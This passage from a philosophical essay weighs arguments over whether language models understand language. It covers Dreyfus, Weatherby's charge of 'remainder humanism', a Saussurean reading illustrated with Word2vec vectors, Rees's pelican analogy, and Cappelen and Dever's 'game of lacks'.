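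Deep Blue showed that Dreyfus had underestimated how far calculation could go in chess. He responded that chess is a closed, formal game, and that success at it is little evidence of an ability to cope with everyday life. He had distinguished formal games from everyday language decades before Deep Blue won, so he did not invent the distinction as an excuse, though it was convenient for him.

Language models are a harder test of Dreyfus's views. Their success fits his claim about rules, since no programmer wrote down the know-how they use. But in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he also argued that a neural network could learn to make humanlike associations from its own experience only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours. Otherwise its trainers would have to specify the right associations. Current chatbots have no such needs or bodies, yet they can talk sensibly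 about most everyday subjects.

Dreyfus died in 2017, before ChatGPT was released. A follower could say that language models learned our sense of what is appropriate second-hand, from human writing and ratings, and so fall under his exception for trainers. That may be right, but the exception then covers so much that we can no longer use his argument to predict what a network without a body will fail to do. To make such a prediction, the follower would have to name a task for which this second-hand sense is not enough.

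### When it is reasonable to change a test

Critics who reject a test of understanding only after a machine passes it are not suspect for that in itself, because often nobody can see the test's flaw until then. In 1979, for example, nobody had shown that a machine without general intelligence could beat a world chess champion by calculation. Deep Blue's success was the evidence that chess was a poor test.

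A better criterion is whether the critic's reason would apply equally to a person. She should be able to name a way of passing the test without the ability in question, give evidence that the machine passed that way, and be prepared to withdraw credit from a human who did the same. If her only complaint is that a machine produced the answers, she has changed the test because a machine passed it.

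Teachers discard exam results if the answers leaked beforehand, whoever took the exam. Researchers have the same reason to discount a model's score on questions that were in its training text, as they did with the published false-belief tasks. Hofstadter's revision also meets the criterion, because we would be amazed by a woman who could beat Kasparov by working through 200 million positions a second, but we would not treat her wins as evidence that she understood poetry.

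Monin told Simmons that with every advance he heard people say it was not real intelligence, just "mimicry and pattern matching". As it stands, this complaint fails the criterion, because people also learn by imitating and recognising patterns. A critic could improve it by specifying a kind of mimicry that doesn't require understanding, such as repeating a familiar answer when the question has changed, and then checking whether the model does this.

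The criterion doesn't require an exam to work equally well for people and machines. Mancoridis and colleagues, for instance, had a legitimate reason to ask models for more than a definition. A student who could define a concept but regularly failed to recognise examples of it would also lose credit.

Some conditions do not favour humans but are still hard to apply to humans consistently. Pothos and Widdows conclude that chatbots now lack only a body and, apparently, awareness. They use the same account of intelligence to argue that humans do not differ in kind from many other animals, which suggests that they did not choose these conditions just because machines still fail them. Requiring a body is still doubtful, because Izzy, in his sensory deprivation chamber, makes almost no use of his body and still seems intelligent. Anyone who insists on this condition has to either explain why merely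 having a body makes the difference or deny that Izzy is intelligent.

A critic who answers each success with a harder test, and never says what would convince her, might also have a good reason for every revision and still have no definite ability in mind. She can avoid this by saying in advance what a system without understanding will be unable to do. Bender and Koller made such a prediction about arithmetic, and it turned out to be wrong.

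## Weatherby's charge of "remainder humanism"

In *Language Machines* (2025), Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, argues that critics such as Bender go wrong by assuming a line between humans and machines before they make any predictions. He calls this habit "remainder humanism". In an interview with Robin Manley, he describes it as saying that "machines can do x, but we can do it better or more truly." He says this sets up a contest like that of John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill.

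Weatherby believes that language models produce real language without intelligence, and that people who are busy defending what sets humans apart from machines fail to notice how strange this is.

### Who the remainder humanists are

Weatherby finds this habit in people who agree on little else. When ChatGPT began to write fluently, he says, Bender fell back on the claim that the essence of language is the speaker's intent. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that language is really a form of cognition, not words. People who expect superintelligence, machines far better than us at everything, concede nearly everything to machines and then ask how humans can survive on what is left.

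"Retreated" is unfair to Bender. She and Koller tied meaning to communicative intent in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, although they were already responding to claims about earlier language models. The charge fits Chomsky even less, because he has not moved the line. Weatherby himself tells Manley that Chomsky has held his view since 1957, and complains that a 2023 newspaper article reused examples from that period. Cappelen and Dever, who don't want to reserve language for humans, also think the models' grammatical sentences don't threaten Chomsky's programme, since a lookup table like Block's could produce them too.

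The superintelligence camp does not claim that humans do anything more truly than machines do. Weatherby actually objects to the camp because he thinks superintelligence is not coming. Programmable Mutter's sympathetic review, *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, explains his reasoning that a language can have biases but not goals, and that the same is true of a mathematical model of a language. But besides modelling English, developers train models on whether their answers satisfy judges or their code passes tests, so we cannot infer what the resulting system will do from the fact that English has no goals.

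### Meaning by difference

Weatherby's alternative comes from Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose ideas gave rise to structuralism in the early twentieth century. As Rees recounts in *Non-Human Words* (2022), Saussure distinguished *parole*, the act of speaking, from *langue*, the system of signs that speakers are born into and that determines what they can say. One can study *langue* without asking who is speaking.

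Saussure thought that a word's meaning, or "value", depends on how it differs from the other words in the system. One of his examples is the French word *mouton*, which is used for both the animal and its meat. English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat, so "sheep" has a different value from *mouton*, even though both can name the same animal.

*Computation and its Connotations*, the deontologistics blog's less sympathetic review of the book, calls Word2vec the clearest vindication of Saussure's idea. Two Word2vec networks that start from different random numbers and are trained on the same text tend to end up with different vectors but similar relations between them. The invented vectors below show how this is possible, using two numbers per word instead of the usual hundreds.

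| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| woman | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| king | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| queen | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |

In network A, king − man + woman = (4, 1) − (1, 1) + (1, 3) = (4, 3), which is the vector for "queen". In network B, the same sum is (−1, 4) − (−1, 1) + (−3, 1) = (−3, 4), which is that network's vector for "queen". No word has the same vector in both networks, so the numbers (4, 3) mean nothing by themselves. Within each network, though, "queen" differs from "king" by the same amount and in the same direction as "woman" differs from "man". In real systems, the sum is usually only close to the vector for "queen".

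Four words are too few to identify a meaning, since "boy", "girl", "prince" and "princess" could form the same pattern. A structuralist would answer that the rest of the vocabulary rules this out, because "boy" is related to "school" in a way that "man" is not. On this view, the language system comes first, rather than being built by attaching words to things one at a time. Naming a rock or one's mother is a "local" function that the system makes possible.

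Weatherby thinks language models fit this picture, because training compresses a vast amount of text into relations between tokens. After "Beware of the", for example, "dog" is much more likely than "Tuesday", and this reflects what the words mean as well as their grammar. He takes from the structuralist Roman Jakobson the idea of a "poetic function", in which language draws attention to the relations among its own parts. He suggests that "LLM" should stand for "large literary machine" rather than "large language model".

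Weatherby concludes that we have captured language "along its most essential axis" because nobody can consistently distinguish the models' writing from ours. He told Manley that his own university turned off its plagiarism software almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared. But this evidence shows only that models have captured what readers and software can detect in a text. Bender thinks the essential part of language is a relation between the text and something outside it, so she could accept the evidence and reject the conclusion.

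The book's evidence is also narrow for a general theory of language. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, notes that its examples are all in English or German and that it ignores aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. This omission is serious because studying people with aphasia could help show how far language and thought are separable.

### Is reference only a local function?

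Bender and Koller asked how a model's words could be about anything, whereas Weatherby explains how a model could produce good sentences whether or not they are about anything. The deontologistics reviewer describes this as "bracketing" reference and intent. That is a reasonable way to study a system of signs, but a study that sets reference aside cannot prove that reference is secondary.

One of Weatherby's examples shows the difficulty. He asked a model about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous work of critical theory, and got a fairly accurate answer. He then asked about a colleague's book on critical theory and mathematics, and the model kept bringing up the idea that mathematics is "socially constructed", which is not the colleague's view. Weatherby explains that few people write about these two topics together, and that those who do often use the phrase. This explains the mistake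 well in terms of relations between words, but the answer is a mistake only because it was about that particular book, and the book says something else.

The deontologistics reviewer also accuses Weatherby of misreading the logician Gottlob Frege by treating what Frege called reference as meaning. Frege observed that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, which is why learning that the morning star is the evening star is informative. Frege therefore agreed that there is more to meaning than reference.

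Frege's example is also awkward for a structuralist. Before astronomers discovered that the morning star and the evening star were the same planet, the two phrases had different places in the language, and studying those differences would not have revealed that they referred to the same thing. Astronomers had to learn that by observing the sky. Their discovery then changed what people wrote, and so changed the system. If facts about what words refer to can change the system, reference can hardly be just a by-product of it.

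Saussure and the externalists may be explaining different things. Saussure thought that the present state of a language explains more about meaning than its past does. Weatherby adds that a trained model is similarly a cross-section of text, since the model doesn't go on learning as people talk to it. For Kripke, by contrast, the past use of "Peano" determines whom Luke is talking about. Both can be right if the present system determines a word's value and the word's history helps determine its reference. In that case, Weatherby has turned to the question of value without answering the one about reference.

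He treats intention similarly. Kirschenbaum uses a joke to support the view that communicative intent is secondary. He swears at the start of a paragraph and later asks whether his readers were really just trying to grasp his intent. Perhaps they weren't, but the joke works only because they assume he swore on purpose.

Weatherby also relies on intention when he discusses poems. In a passage in the Programmable Mutter review, he says that a poem unites poetry with an intention, so a language model can write poetry but "only a person can write a poem." This sounds very much like remainder humanism. He could reply that producing poetic language and deliberately making a poem are different activities, and that he is not calling one a truer version of the other. That would be a good reply, but Bender could say the same about producing sentences and meaning something by them.

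### Rees's pelicans

Tobias Rees, who founded a studio combining philosophy, art and technology, makes a broader accusation in the interview *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*. He says that doubts about whether AI is "really" intelligent almost always express "a nostalgia for human exceptionalism". He compares the doubters to pelicans who insist that only pelicans really know how to fly, and recommends dropping the word "really".

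The pelicans are wrong because sparrows also keep themselves in the air by beating their wings. They would be right to say that a thrown stone does not really fly. The comparison therefore assumes that AI is like the sparrow and not the stone, which the doubters dispute.

Rees's standard is that intelligence involves learning from experience, logical understanding and the ability to apply abstractions to new situations. This is sensible, but he also counts the spiral arms of galaxies among the other kinds of intelligence, and they do not seem to learn from experience.

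In *Non-Human Words*, Rees argues that Bender's objection depends on a recent idea of what humans are. He says ancient and medieval writers saw language as giving access to a divine order, while Descartes and Hobbes saw it as a tool for naming things and gaining knowledge. In his account, people came to see themselves as creatures who invent meaning in a meaningless world only in the early twentieth century, with the philosopher Ernst Cassirer. Rees concludes that the critics' concept of language is neither timeless nor universal.

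That may be so, but the concept of a virus is about as recent, and viruses are real. His argument also oversimplifies the history. Rees quotes Descartes's remarks about parrots, and Bender's complaint about "stochastic parrots" is much closer to those remarks than to Cassirer.

Rees himself thinks human intelligence has dimensions that AI seems to lack, above all that each of us has to live a life and make sense of it. He rightly doesn't regard this view as nostalgic, so a sceptic can also point to a difference between humans and AI without being nostalgic.

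### Three charges in one

Accusations like these combine three claims: a psychological one, that people change the standard for what is special about humans when machines meet it; a methodological one, that they define the special human property only by what machines lack; and a metaphysical one, that there is no such property. Weatherby makes the psychological claim when he says that fluent machines cause people with a stake in human language to "freak out", and the methodological one when he speaks of a remainder. According to the Programmable Mutter review, he also makes the metaphysical claim by denying that there is any fundamental human essence for machines to erode.

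Supporting the psychological charge requires a record of what people said before and after a machine succeeded. Santoro and Monin's experiments provide something like this for the general public, but only for views about what is essential to being human. Supporting the charge against a particular critic requires comparing that critic's earlier and later writings, which in the cases of Bender and Chomsky does not support it.

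Readers can check the methodological charge from the definition alone, without any history. In his endorsement of *Language Machines*, Ted Underwood describes the target as a human essence defined as "the shrinking negative space left by technology". The blogger at ayjay similarly worried that if he set his students only assignments that chatbots can't yet do, he would be like a theologian who worships a "God of the gaps", found only where human knowledge fails.

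A good test is whether someone who had never heard of computers could apply the definition to a dog or a newborn baby. Communicative intent passes, since one can ask whether a dog that barks at the door is trying to tell its owner something. "Whatever chatbots can't do" fails. A property can pass this test even if only humans turn out to have it.

The metaphysical charge needs the most support, because a bad definition can still pick out something real. In the 1970s doctors spoke of "non-A, non-B hepatitis", which they could define only by the viruses they had ruled out. In 1989 researchers found the virus responsible for most of these cases, now known as hepatitis C. To show that nothing corresponds to "original intentionality", one would need an argument about human thought, such as Dennett's, and the success of language models is not enough. Weatherby remarks that computers don't understand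 computation either, but they do it. Computers can therefore compute without understanding computation, but some people, such as Turing, have understood it.

Even if sceptics are nostalgic, that doesn't refute their arguments. A nervous passenger who says the wing is cracked is right if it is cracked. Motives are easy to find on the other side too. Rees is a visiting fellow at Google, but that would be an equally bad reason to dismiss him.

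### A condition that parrots fail

Sceptics can best answer the methodological charge by naming a condition that applies to humans, animals and machines alike. The deontologistics reviewer takes one from the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. In their version of the conceptual-role view, understanding a word is mainly knowing what follows from sentences that contain it. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees something red doesn't understand "red", because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they are not green. A blind biologist can't recognise a tiger by sight, but she still understands "tiger" if she knows such things as that tigers are animals.

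This condition isn't meant to exclude machines, and a chatbot seems to come much closer to meeting it than the parrot does. The reviewer's reservation is that language models learn what words imply in the same way as what they merely bring to mind, without separating the two. In the answer about mathematics, for example, critical theory may bring social construction to mind, but it doesn't follow that a book on the subject defends it. The reviewer suggests that reasoning models may be learning to separate the two, because developers train some of them on results that can be checked. If so, the condition that counted against earlier models would count in favour of later ones, without sceptics having changed it.

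### The game of lacks

Cappelen and Dever assess such conditions one at a time, using a method they call the "game of lacks". The sceptic moves first, claiming that a model cannot have some feature because it lacks something the feature requires. Butlin and Viebahn, for instance, argue that models cannot assert anything because a speaker who asserts something must be open to sanctions for getting it wrong. Sanctions have to be bad for the speaker, and nothing is bad for a model because it has no interests.

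One reply is that AI systems don't need whatever they are said to lack. The best way to show this is to find someone who can think or talk without it, and the obvious place to look is among humans, who vary enormously. Cappelen and Dever call this the anti-discrimination response. For example, when the computer scientist Murray Shanahan says that models don't share our "form of life", Cappelen and Dever answer that some people have always lived very differently from the majority and could still think and talk. To those who say that thinking requires a body, they reply that most believers think their gods can think without one, and that nobody presents research on embodied cognition as a proof of atheism.

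This response works well against conditions that only typical humans meet, but Cappelen and Dever sometimes use it to argue for more than it shows. Shanahan also says that a system has beliefs only if it can update them in light of evidence. Cappelen and Dever reply that many people are dogmatic and still have beliefs. But a man who will never reconsider his politics still stops believing that his bus is coming when he sees it drive away. He can update his beliefs but doesn't do so about politics, so he isn't an example of someone who has beliefs without being able to update them. Similarly, some people can't see and others can't hear, but it doesn't follow that someone could understand English without any contact with the world.

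The other reply is that the feature is needed but the model has it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the text a model receives could be a kind of perception, since a causal chain leads from the world through people's writing to the model. One can also turn the sceptic's argument around. Suppose we think that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that the killer must have owned a gun and that Smith didn't. If Smith has signed a confession, and the only reason to think he had no gun is that most people in the area don't, we should conclude that he owned one. But if a careful search found no gun, and our only evidence against him was that he owed Jones money, we should reconsider whether he did it.

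Probability makes the choice clearer. If having feature *F* requires having *L*, then

*P*(*F*) ≤ *P*(*L*).

Someone who is 90 percent sure that Claude answers questions, and certain that answering requires understanding, cannot consistently be only 20 percent sure that Claude understands. She has to raise the 20, lower the 90 or doubt that answering requires understanding. The formula doesn't determine which she should do, because that depends on how good her original evidence was.

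Cappelen and Dever think that people's judgments in billions of conversations with ChatGPT count for far more than a few theorists' reactions to a "weird little story about an octopus". But a billion people who see the sun cross the sky do not provide a billion independent reasons to think it goes round the earth. Cappelen and Dever also recommend externalism as the best theory of reference, and philosophers accept externalism largely because of stories such as Twin Earth, which is at least as weird as the octopus story.

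They also say that their confidence in all their philosophical arguments is "orders of magnitude lower" than their confidence that ChatGPT understands our questions. Taken literally, this would mean they think their replies are probably wrong, so they must be exaggerating. But the remark confirms that readers who doubt the original observation will get limited help from the rest of the book.

The game would be useless if the defender could always win by turning the argument around. In the 1960s, someone could have said that ELIZA obviously answered questions, so it must have had whatever answering questions requires. Cappelen and Dever reject this because ELIZA's abilities were narrow and inflexible, and it could hardly adjust to what people told it. Their reply is itself an argument from a lack, and a good one, since people who understand a conversation can adjust to what they hear.
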